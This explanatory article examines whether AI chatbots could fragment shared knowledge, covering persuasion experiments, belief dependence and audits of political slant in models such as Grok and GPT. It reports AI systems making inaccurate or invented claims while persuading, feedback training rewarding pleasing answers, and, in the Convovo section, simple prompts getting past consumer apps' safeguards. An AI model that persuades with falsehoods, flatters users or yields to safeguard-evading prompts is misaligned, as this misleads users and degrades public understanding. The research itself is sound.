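# Epistemic fragmentation by AI: when people's beliefs follow the systems they consult

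## The claim, its steps and its terms

Epistemic fragmentation is a breakdown of shared knowledge in which groups within a society hold conflicting pictures of the facts and do not engage with one another's. Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, argue that AI systems could cause this fragmentation. An AI system here means the product a person talks to, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, which combines a language model with its developer's instructions, search tools and memory. The researchers worry that people's beliefs about the world would come to depend on which product they use, and that users of different products would no longer agree on facts they once shared. The opposite prediction is that if AI systems give everybody much the same answers, they could provide political opponents with a common source of facts.

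### The 2023 passage

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, is a survey of possible AI disasters written for a general audience. It warns that in a world with widespread persuasive AI systems, people's beliefs might be "almost entirely determined ...". Unsure whom to trust and afraid that any outside information might be a sophisticated lie, people could retreat into ideological enclaves, groups that share a worldview and discount information from outside it. This would erode "consensus reality". It would also weaken people's ability to cooperate and to address collective action problems, in which all would gain if all contributed but each does better by leaving the work to others. Humanity would then find it harder to discuss how to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

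Hendrycks and colleagues cite nothing in the paragraph. Nearby, they cite *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Burtell and Woodside, for the point that AI systems could talk to millions of users at once. That essay on AI persuasion shares an author with the survey. They also cite a 2020 study of fabricated political video for the suggestion that people might fall back on a handful of authoritative sources, and press reports for their remarks on people who pay for chatbot companions. None of these sources compares the beliefs of people who use different AI systems. The passage uses "might" and "could", and it is fairest to read it as a hypothesis about the future.

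The passage appears in a chapter on malicious use, but the mechanism doesn't require a malicious actor. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of this.

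Other writers attribute the same outcome to different causes. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes many groups using persuasion tools to advance many different ideas, until the world splinters into isolated "epistemic communities". In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the cause is personalization, as recommendation systems begin to create content for each viewer as well as select it. The 2023 passage differs from both in emphasizing the choice of AI system.

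### Six steps

Spelled out, the passage contains at least six claims.

1. AI systems strongly change what their users believe.
2. Different AI systems give different answers to the same factual questions.
3. Different people rely on different systems. For the split to follow political lines, people with different politics must also tend to choose different ones, a tendency called sorting.
4. People come to distrust information from outside their own group.
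5. The body of facts that nearly everyone accepts shrinks.
6. Cooperation fails, and with it public discussion of existential risk.

Researchers can test the claims about persuasion, differing answers and reliance separately, using existing systems. They can run experiments to measure how much a conversation with a system changes someone's beliefs. They can audit several systems by asking them the same questions and comparing the answers. They can also survey people about which systems they use.

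Distrust of outsiders can also be measured, but its cause is harder to establish, since people had reasons to distrust their opponents' sources long before chatbots. It depends less on the earlier steps than it seems to, because a widespread belief that AI could deceive people may be enough to produce distrust, even if AI systems persuade hardly anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, Beth Barnes and Ozzie Gooen have written scenarios that bear on this step. The shrinking of shared facts, by contrast, is a consequence of earlier steps, and requires either persuasion, differing answers and divided use together, or distrust on a large scale. The failure of cooperation depends on that shrinkage and on a further empirical premise, that people must agree on the facts in order to cooperate.

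Burtell and Woodside give the strongest version of the first step. If AI systems became more persuasive than, for instance, 99% of humans, and machines came to hold most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs "may become highly correlated with those of machines". People's beliefs might then depend on the few who run the systems, or might drift towards whatever the systems have an incentive to promote, such as beliefs that make people more profitable consumers. Burtell and Woodside don't assume AI will become this persuasive. An AI system can draft many replies, pick the most persuasive and never tire, but it has no body or first-hand experience, and people often distrust new technology.

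Beliefs that follow the machines need not diverge, however. If the machines agree, so will their users. A little arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Suppose two political groups, A and B, hold average beliefs *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> about some quantity, and that using an AI system moves each person a fraction *w* of the way towards that system's answer. There are two systems, with answers *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>. A share *p*<sub>A</sub> of group A and a share *p*<sub>B</sub> of group B use the first system, and everyone else uses the second. The gap between the groups afterwards is

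(1 − *w*)(*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>) + *w*(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>).

In an invented example, the groups start 40 points apart, the systems' answers are 30 points apart, 60% of group A and 40% of group B use the first system, and people move a tenth of the way towards their system's answer. The new gap is 36 + 0.6 = 36.6 points, so the groups have moved slightly closer, although the first three steps all hold to some degree. Stronger persuasion would narrow the gap further, to 6 points if people adopted their system's answer outright. The gap grows only when the difference in use multiplied by the difference in answers exceeds the existing gap. For example, if all of group A and none of group B used the first system, and the answers were 60 points apart, the gap would rise from 40 to 42 points.

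This toy model leaves out distrust and assumes that each system gives all its users the same answer. A system that told each group what that group already believed could keep the groups apart without any sorting. Even so, the calculations show why evidence that AI systems are strongly persuasive is not enough to tell whether they bring a divided public together or push it further apart.

### How an AI system comes to answer as it does

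Two companies' AI systems can answer the same question differently because the companies can make different choices at each stage that shapes an answer. A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text, so that it learns to continue a passage as human writers would, misconceptions included. Burtell and Woodside mention GPT-3, an early model, which answered a question about cold weather by claiming that global warming is a hoax. In the next stage, feedback training, people rate answers or choose the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. This can make a model more accurate. Burtell and Woodside report that GPT-4's score on a test of truthful answering rose from about 29% to 59% after feedback training. But this training can also reward answers that please people. The developer then adds written instructions, which the model receives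 along with the user's question and which may set its tone or tell it how to treat political topics. Many systems also search the web before they reply, so their answers depend on what the search returns. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes what an AI agent retrieves, and how it distributes its attention, central to the kind of knowledge it produces. Finally, a system with memory can use what it has stored about the user from earlier conversations. Memory and the wording of the question can also lead a single system to answer two people differently.

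### What counts as fragmentation

The definition at the head of this section follows Marchal, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They write about individuals, while the argument about AI systems is mostly about groups. The definition requires both that people have conflicting understandings of reality and that they fail to share or engage with each other's beliefs. Two laboratories that publish contradictory results and criticize each other's methods meet only the first condition. Marchal and colleagues expect fragmentation to come from feedback training and personalization. An assistant that learns to conform to its user's worldview could entrench the user's existing beliefs and make them harder to correct.

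In 2021, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues used the term in an earlier and narrower sense. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, which is about advertising, fragmentation means that people cannot see what a platform shows to others. Every reader of a printed newspaper sees the same advertisements, so a financial adviser can report a fraudulent tax scheme that would never have fooled her. Online, a platform can show that advertisement only to people in financial difficulty, and the adviser never learns that it exists. Fragmentation in this sense does not require people to hold conflicting beliefs. Milano and colleagues stress that someone might see a varied range of advertisements, and so not be in a "filter bubble", but still know nothing of what others see. They add that the problem extends to other systems that filter and personalize information.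 Private conversations with an AI system fit the description well, since no one else sees the answers.

*The Verification Crisis* (2026) uses "epistemic fragmentation" more loosely, for a state in which people no longer believe that truth can be known. Several of the experts it surveyed fear that AI-generated content will lead to this. But a whole population could become sceptical without splitting into groups with rival accounts of the facts. Its loss is better described as a loss of consensus reality, the body of facts that nearly everyone in a society accepts and expects others to accept. The expectation matters because people who negotiate or argue have to assume that the other side accepts some of the same facts. (Game theorists have a related concept, common knowledge.) Fragmentation and general cynicism are both ways to lose consensus reality.

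Experts regard this family of risks as serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which participants saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. The panel placed false information among the five most severe risks for the next five years if organizations and governments carry on as they are. Loss of consensus reality, listed as a separate risk, fell outside the top five. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, so they don't support any particular step of the argument.

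Disagreement about values is one of several other conditions that resemble fragmentation and often accompany it. Two people may accept the same estimate of how many jobs a carbon tax would eliminate and still disagree about whether the tax is worth it, and learning more facts may not resolve their disagreement. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) uses a formal model to show that people can also divide over facts when values play no part. Its simulated agents form beliefs on several unrelated topics and share evidence, but tend to mistrust evidence from agents whose beliefs differ from their own. Factions emerge with opposed beliefs across all the topics, although the agents have no ideology, identity or economic interests.

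Opinion polarizes when people's positions on a question move towards opposite ends of a scale. This can happen on abortion, for example, while everyone accepts the same medical facts. A society can also fragment without polarizing, if it splits into ten groups with incompatible accounts rather than two camps. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for hostility between parties, which is a matter of feeling. Marchal and colleagues list partisan animosity separately from reduced trust in mainstream news among the effects that studies link to fake news and unreliable websites.

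With AI, fragmentation is most easily confused with everyone being wrong together. If a whole population consults one mistaken system, belief dependence (the degree to which the choice of AI system causes what people believe) may be very high even though there is no fragmentation. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns of such a "monoculture of advice", but leaves open when a shared AI input makes people's decisions converge and when it makes them more idiosyncratic. The chapter that defines fragmentation also lists a more homogeneous supply of information as a risk. The evidence for uniformity currently seems stronger. According to *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), a review by Yang, Casper and colleagues, feedback loops between people and AI systems already drive homogenization and "may potentially lead to fragmentation".

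### Two cases

Supporters of two parties can loathe each other while accepting the same figures for crime, inflation and votes cast. Their society may be in deep trouble, but it has not fragmented in the sense used here. An AI system that gave both sides accurate answers would change little, because neither side is missing any facts. If AI systems made the loathing worse, that would be a real harm but not evidence for the 2023 claim.

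Suppose two towns on the same river trade, intermarry and like each other. One believes that a factory upstream has poisoned the water, the other believes that tests have cleared it, and nobody raises the subject, to keep the peace. The towns are fragmented on that question, though a survey of mutual dislike would not detect this. If they started comparing test results and arguing about them, they would have an ordinary factual dispute, even before anyone changed their mind. But if each town had its account from private conversations with a different AI system, the townspeople might not know that they disagreed. The narrower kind of fragmentation, not seeing what others have been told, would then keep the wider kind in place.

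## How strongly conversations with an AI system change beliefs

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine beliefs "almost entirely determined" by the AI systems that people use most. Testing this requires a measure of how much the choice of system matters. Suppose researchers randomly assigned half of a large population to rely on one AI system and half to rely on another, then asked everyone the same question a year later. Belief dependence is the share of the total variation in answers that lies between the two groups rather than among people who used the same system. It applies only to that question, that pair of systems and that length of time. It ranges from 0%, where the two groups have the same average answer, to 100%, where anyone who knew which system a person used would know exactly what that person believed.

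Variation here means variance, the average squared distance from the overall mean. If the groups are equal in size and their means differ by *D*, each mean lies *D*/2 from the overall mean, so the difference between the groups contributes *D*²/4. If *s* is the spread of answers inside each group (the standard deviation), differences among users of the same system contribute *s*². The share is therefore

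(*D*²/4) / (*D*²/4 + *s*²).

Some invented figures show how the formula works on a scale from 0 to 100. If the users of two systems differ by 10 points on average, and the spread among users of each system is 25 points, the share is 25/650, or about 4%. If they differ by 60 points and the spread is only 10, the share is 900/1,000, or 90%. "Almost entirely determined" therefore requires both a wide gap between the users of different systems and close agreement among users of the same one. A share of 90% needs a gap six times the spread, so a spread of 25 points would need a gap of 150, which is more than the scale allows.

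Persuasion can widen the gap between groups and reduce the spread within each, because it pulls the users of a system towards a single answer. In the toy model of the previous section, each person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards their system's answer. Suppose the two groups start with the same beliefs and a spread of 25, and the systems' answers are 60 points apart. If people move a tenth of the way, belief dependence is below 2%. It reaches 90% only if they move about 71% of the way.

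The random assignment in this definition has to be imaginary because comparing actual users can miss belief dependence. If everyone in a country used the same system, a survey would find no differences between users of different systems. Belief dependence could still be high, because moving half the country to another system might change what those people believed.

### Influence and selection

The same formula means something different in a survey of actual users, because people choose their own systems. Suppose a survey finds that users of system A put the human share of recent global warming 10 points higher than users of system B do. The two systems may give different answers that their users have accepted, or people who already held the higher estimate may have preferred system A, without either system changing anyone's mind. Age, occupation or an employer's software contract could also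 affect both which system people use and what they believe. The gap and the 4% would be the same in every case.

Selection can also hide influence. If system A's users started out 10 points lower than system B's and system A raised their estimates by 10 points, the survey would find no gap. Asking people before and after they start using a system helps somewhat, but other things may change their beliefs in the meantime. Random assignment is more reliable because the groups differ only by chance before the conversations begin, so most of the evidence below comes from experiments.

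### What one conversation can do

AI systems can now change political attitudes more than skilled people can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

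The AI systems moved attitudes by about 14 points compared with the control group in the first two experiments. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the issues and had been paid to research them. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised donations by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

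The effect varies a good deal by subject and country. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in those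 two countries changed how they said they would vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

The American shifts are large by the standards of political campaigning, though they look small. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. But a shift of a few points is far smaller than it would be if people's beliefs depended mainly on the chatbot. Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, so their views probably had less room to change than those of people considering an unfamiliar policy. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift in the research by Lin and colleagues came from a conversation about a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. People who knew less about politics were also the easiest to persuade.

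Chatbots moved opponents of a candidate more than they moved people who already supported the candidate. How this affects fragmentation depends on which systems people use. If they choose systems that share their politics, they will mostly hear arguments for what they already believe, and the large effects on opponents will rarely apply to them. Persuasion will tend to bring people closer to the other side if they use systems that argue against their views.

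These experiments also provide only partial evidence for the 2023 claim, which concerns shared facts, because they mainly measured support for candidates and agreement with policies. Someone can come to support a policy after learning one new fact about it, or after an argument changes which facts seem important, without changing any factual belief that divides the parties. AI conversations have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so they can change factual beliefs, but a 14-point shift on a policy scale does not show that factual beliefs shifted by the same amount.

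### Facts, tailoring and size

Tailoring arguments to the individual has so far made AI systems only slightly more persuasive, despite the obvious fear that they will learn a person's weaknesses and exploit them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with British adults on 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons. Others had also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalization increased the effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

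Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model. Developers' choices after that initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to pick, from at least a dozen possible replies, the one it predicted would change a person's mind the most. Sending those replies raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with an unmodified version of GPT-4o from 2024. If this holds generally, many groups besides the largest developers will have access to persuasive systems.

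Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing models to appeal to listeners' moral values or draw out their experiences, techniques that campaigners have used with some success, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots were far less persuasive when prevented from using facts.

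In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the AI systems may have been more persuasive because they could write faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI systems write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had received eight hours of coaching. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among the groups of persuaders. Limiting speed and length may also have changed other things about the conversations, so this doesn't prove that the claims alone explain the advantage, but it fits the results of the instruction to use facts.

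Conversation may matter too, although the evidence conflicts. In three experiments with 4,829 participants, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed that written messages can persuade people without any exchange (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*). In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction. Hackenburg's experiments were larger and deserve more weight, but a conversation also lets a model present more information than a short message.

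### What happened to accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

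False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts to fabricate.

Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the work of Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates in all three countries, even though the researchers had instructed the chatbots to stick to facts.

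People could form different pictures of the world even if AI systems were perfectly accurate. One system could tell its users only about the costs of a policy and another only about its benefits, and every claim might pass fact-checking. Each system's users would be better informed than before, but the two groups might disagree more. Rand himself warns that accurate claims can mislead by omission.

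### How long the effect lasts

Most of the measured change in belief faded within a month. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained at that point, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters did. The remaining effect is far too large to be explained only by participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

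A longer follow-up found that less of the effect lasted. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their comparison with human experts to rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after the conversations. About two thirds of those in the attitude experiments (2,782 people) did so. Among them, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had not registered the follow-up analysis in advance, but return rates were similar in the AI and human conditions, and the AI advantage remained after they corrected for dropout.

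The formula for belief dependence can be applied to two hypothetical systems that argue opposite sides of an issue with equal success, so that the gap between their users is twice the effect of one conversation. If the spread among each system's users is 25 points, an effect of 12.9 points would give a belief dependence of about 21% immediately after the conversation, and an effect of 1.9 points would give about 0.6% several months later. The 25-point spread is an assumption, but no reasonable spread would bring the later figure close to "almost entirely".

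### Slanted answers without a sales pitch

The systems in these experiments argued to persuade. People ordinarily ask an AI system for information or advice, and any political slant is likely to be less obvious. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied something closer to this ordinary use. They recruited 299 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants didn't know that the model might be slanted. They could ask it anything, but had to send at least three messages for each task.

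In the first task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, as they might have asked a search engine, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. Their views still tended to move with the model's slant. Democrats who used the conservative version came to favour conservative proposals more than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version came to favour them less than Republicans who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the conservative version didn't move significantly further than those who used the neutral one, probably because they already agreed with it. On liberal proposals, the neutral version moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal version had no more effect than that.

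The second task asked participants to divide a city's money among four services. They proposed a budget, received the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. Democrats who used the conservative model reduced education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and increased the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education. These are large changes for a short exchange, although the budget was imaginary and participants had no stake in the outcome.

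The evidence is mixed on whether people resist an AI system's slant when they notice it. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, those who recognized the slant were influenced about as much as those who did not, but people who notice bias may differ from the rest in other ways. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on economic misconceptions that points in the opposite direction. Participants were assigned to different conditions, including one with heavy partisan bias, and then held three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the consensus among academic economists. Perceived bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. This is better evidence about the effect of suspicion because participants did not choose their own condition. A system with a partisan reputation may therefore have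 less influence over its opponents than one that people think is neutral.

### Deference

People can also adopt an answer without being argued into it. Someone who asks an AI system whether violent crime rose last year may simply believe its one-line reply. This is deference, in which the user accepts an answer because they trust the system that gave it. In persuasion, the system offers reasons or other appeals that the user could weigh and resist. A single conversation can involve both, as when a user accepts a system's statistics on trust and then finds its argument from them convincing.

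Deference fits the 2023 claim better than persuasion does in some respects. It takes seconds, requires no interest in politics and applies to the many questions on which a user has no prior view. In the toy model, a person who simply accepts the system's answer moves all the way to it, so *w* is 1. Jones and Bergen (2024) suggest in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that as people talk to AI systems more often and come to treat them as assistants or colleagues, they might increasingly trust and defer to them. They also allow that AI might have little effect overall, for instance because AI-written arguments for opposing sides cancel out.

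Deferring to an AI system once may have little effect on what a person later believes. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) say that to hand the formation of a belief over to an AI system, a person must adopt the belief because of the system's output, then reason or act on it, and keep doing so over time and in other situations. A fact that a user looks up and promptly forgets would not qualify. The person may still feel that they reached the belief independently. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI system for a grocery store, goes to the expensive one it recommends, and keeps shopping there until other people, and eventually the newcomer too, associate the newcomer with the store's wealthier customers.

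The experiments on persuasion can't show how often people accept an AI system's answer on its authority rather than because of its arguments. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, 48% of participants asked the model what it thought of their allocation, which suggests some willingness to be guided. But the model also gave reasons, so some of the change may have come from argument. There is some evidence that authority doesn't play a large role in persuasion itself. Waldron reports that a chatbot's arguments weakened people's conspiracy beliefs even when they thought it was a human expert. The content probably persuaded them, but this result is little evidence about questions to which people want only a quick answer. A direct test could give some users a bare answer and others the same answer with supporting arguments, then check months later which users still believed it.

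### From one paid conversation to years of use

Research on news media offers a comparison for longer exposure. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, which changes where people get information instead of presenting them with a single argument. Fisher and colleagues cite this work among studies in which biased political news influenced its audience. The design also addresses selection, because viewers change channels in response to the researchers' offer rather than their own taste. A similar study of AI would pay regular users of one system to switch to another for several months, then compare their beliefs with those of similar users who received no offer.

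The comparison with television is limited because a channel broadcasts the same programme to everyone and chooses the subjects, whereas the user of an AI system decides what to ask and can challenge the reply. People who must be paid to watch an opposing channel would probably not have chosen it themselves, so an effect on them would show that changing sources can matter, but not that people often do it.

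No experiment described here followed people who relied on different everyday AI systems for months. Researchers chose the subject, paid participants to discuss it and instructed the system to take one side. Nature Asia points out that participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, people can close the conversation, ask another source or never raise politics. Rand thinks it is hard to get people to engage with a persuasive chatbot in the first place. For these reasons, the experiments probably overstate how much a typical conversation changes beliefs.

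These studies may still understate the effect of long use, because they don't measure what happens when conversations accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues call this an open question in their 2026 study. Suppose each conversation leaves a lasting shift of 1.9 points, the amount that remained in their follow-up. If the shifts from thirty conversations simply added up, they would move a person 57 points, more than half of the scale. If later conversations only repeated the first, the lasting shift might still be 1.9 points. If the user also heard good arguments from the other side over the same period, there could be no lasting shift.

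## How far competing AI systems differ in their answers

The beliefs of people who use different AI systems for years could diverge because of that use only if the systems gave them different answers. Researchers' audits from 2026 appear to contradict one another on how much the answers differ. In one, two leading models picked the same election candidate in fewer than a tenth of races. In another, models from rival companies agreed with each other more closely than politicians from the same party do.

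### How an audit works

An auditor who questions AI systems has to decide what counts as an answer. A forced choice, such as naming one candidate or marking a point on a scale, is easy to count but leaves the system no room to hedge or explain. A free answer is closer to what users normally see, but someone has to judge which way it leans. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, argues that making a system choose from fixed responses misrepresents ordinary use, where political slant is more likely to appear in the details of long, open-ended answers.

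The auditor also has to choose how to reach the system. The quickest way is the developer's programming interface (API), which lets researchers send thousands of questions from their own code. But the API may lack instructions, search tools and memory that the consumer app adds. A team at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent election questions through the users' own accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

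Results can go out of date within weeks. The team repeated the audit about a week after the election, this time asking whom participants should have voted for. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an organization that compiles voting information with election officials, but none did afterwards.

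Search also affects a model's answers, because a model without it can draw only on its training and the text of the question. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes differences between online and offline answers as early as the 2024 US election.

### Two models and nearly 500 races

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, found the widest gap between two models. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes the study, which covered nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor in the 2026 midterms. The researchers asked two models, through their APIs, whom to vote for in each race and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. They named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. This last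 figure mostly follows from the first two, because models with those preferences could agree in at most 11% of races between a Democrat and a Republican.

OpenAI objected that an API test whose prompt demands a recommendation doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok did decline to choose when the researchers first asked them the same question, and the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT rarely recommended anyone. Parikh answered that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards and produce largely the same recommendations. He was more concerned about general conversations, such as those about which issues matter most in an election, where a slant could appear without the user asking for voting advice.

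The two models also searched for different things. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents. Its answers relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok used some nonpartisan election sites, but it also cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and the social network X in 41%. Grok was more likely to choose a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, so its choices did not depend on party alone.

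Parikh reran 30 races with search turned off, at the request of the news site TechCrunch. GPT chose Democrats in 24, a Republican in one, and declined to decide in five. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is already in its weights, the numbers set during training, whereas Grok's result depends on its search terms and sources. The evidence about GPT is fairly clear, even from 30 races, but the evidence about Grok is weaker because it made so few choices. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* adds that every API request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If these contained instructions from the developer, they may have affected the answers too.

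### One side or both

An earlier test by the Washington Post left the models free to avoid taking sides. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how the newspaper used more than two dozen questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The models answered through their APIs in no more than 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today gives the results for four of the models:

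| Model's developer | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Apart from Grok, these models hardly differed in which side they favoured, but they did differ in how often they took a side. When the newspaper asked about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections, OpenAI's model supported overturning the decision, while Google's and Anthropic's each presented opposing views. Google's Gemini even gave arguments for and against the United States conquering new territory by force, while no other model made a case for conquest.

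The figures are imprecise because the sample was small. OpenAI's 3% was a single answer, which implies about 30 questions in all, so Grok gave only about two more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Google and OpenAI told the newspaper that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space to give context. The 30-word limit probably made some answers more one-sided, but Gemini fitted both sides within it.

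Grok gave slightly more left-leaning than right-leaning answers in June but overwhelmingly recommended Republicans in the Convovo study. Convovo tested a later version, Grok 4.7 instead of 4.3, and gave it a different task. These results don't show how much of the difference comes from the new version and how much from the task or the search results.

### Rival models that agree

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), independent researcher Joel Barmettler found much closer agreement among models on Swiss policy questions. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. The models had to respond to policies, such as a national minimum wage, with yes, rather yes, rather no or no, scored as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Among 19 flagship models from different model families, the average agreement between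 two models was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between two politicians from the same party.

This is not the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. If *M* is the average squared difference between their answers, the agreement score is

100 × (1 − *M*/10,000).

Barmettler used 67 policy questions. Two models that gave identical answers to 62 of them, but answered the other five with "yes" and "no" respectively, would score about 92.5%. Two models that always agreed on yes or no but never on how strongly, with one answering "yes" or "no" where the other answered "rather yes" or "rather no", would score 93.75%. Scores also run higher than they might seem to, since two respondents who picked answers at random would average about 69%. The comparison with party colleagues is therefore more informative than the percentage, and it suggests that the models are politically close.

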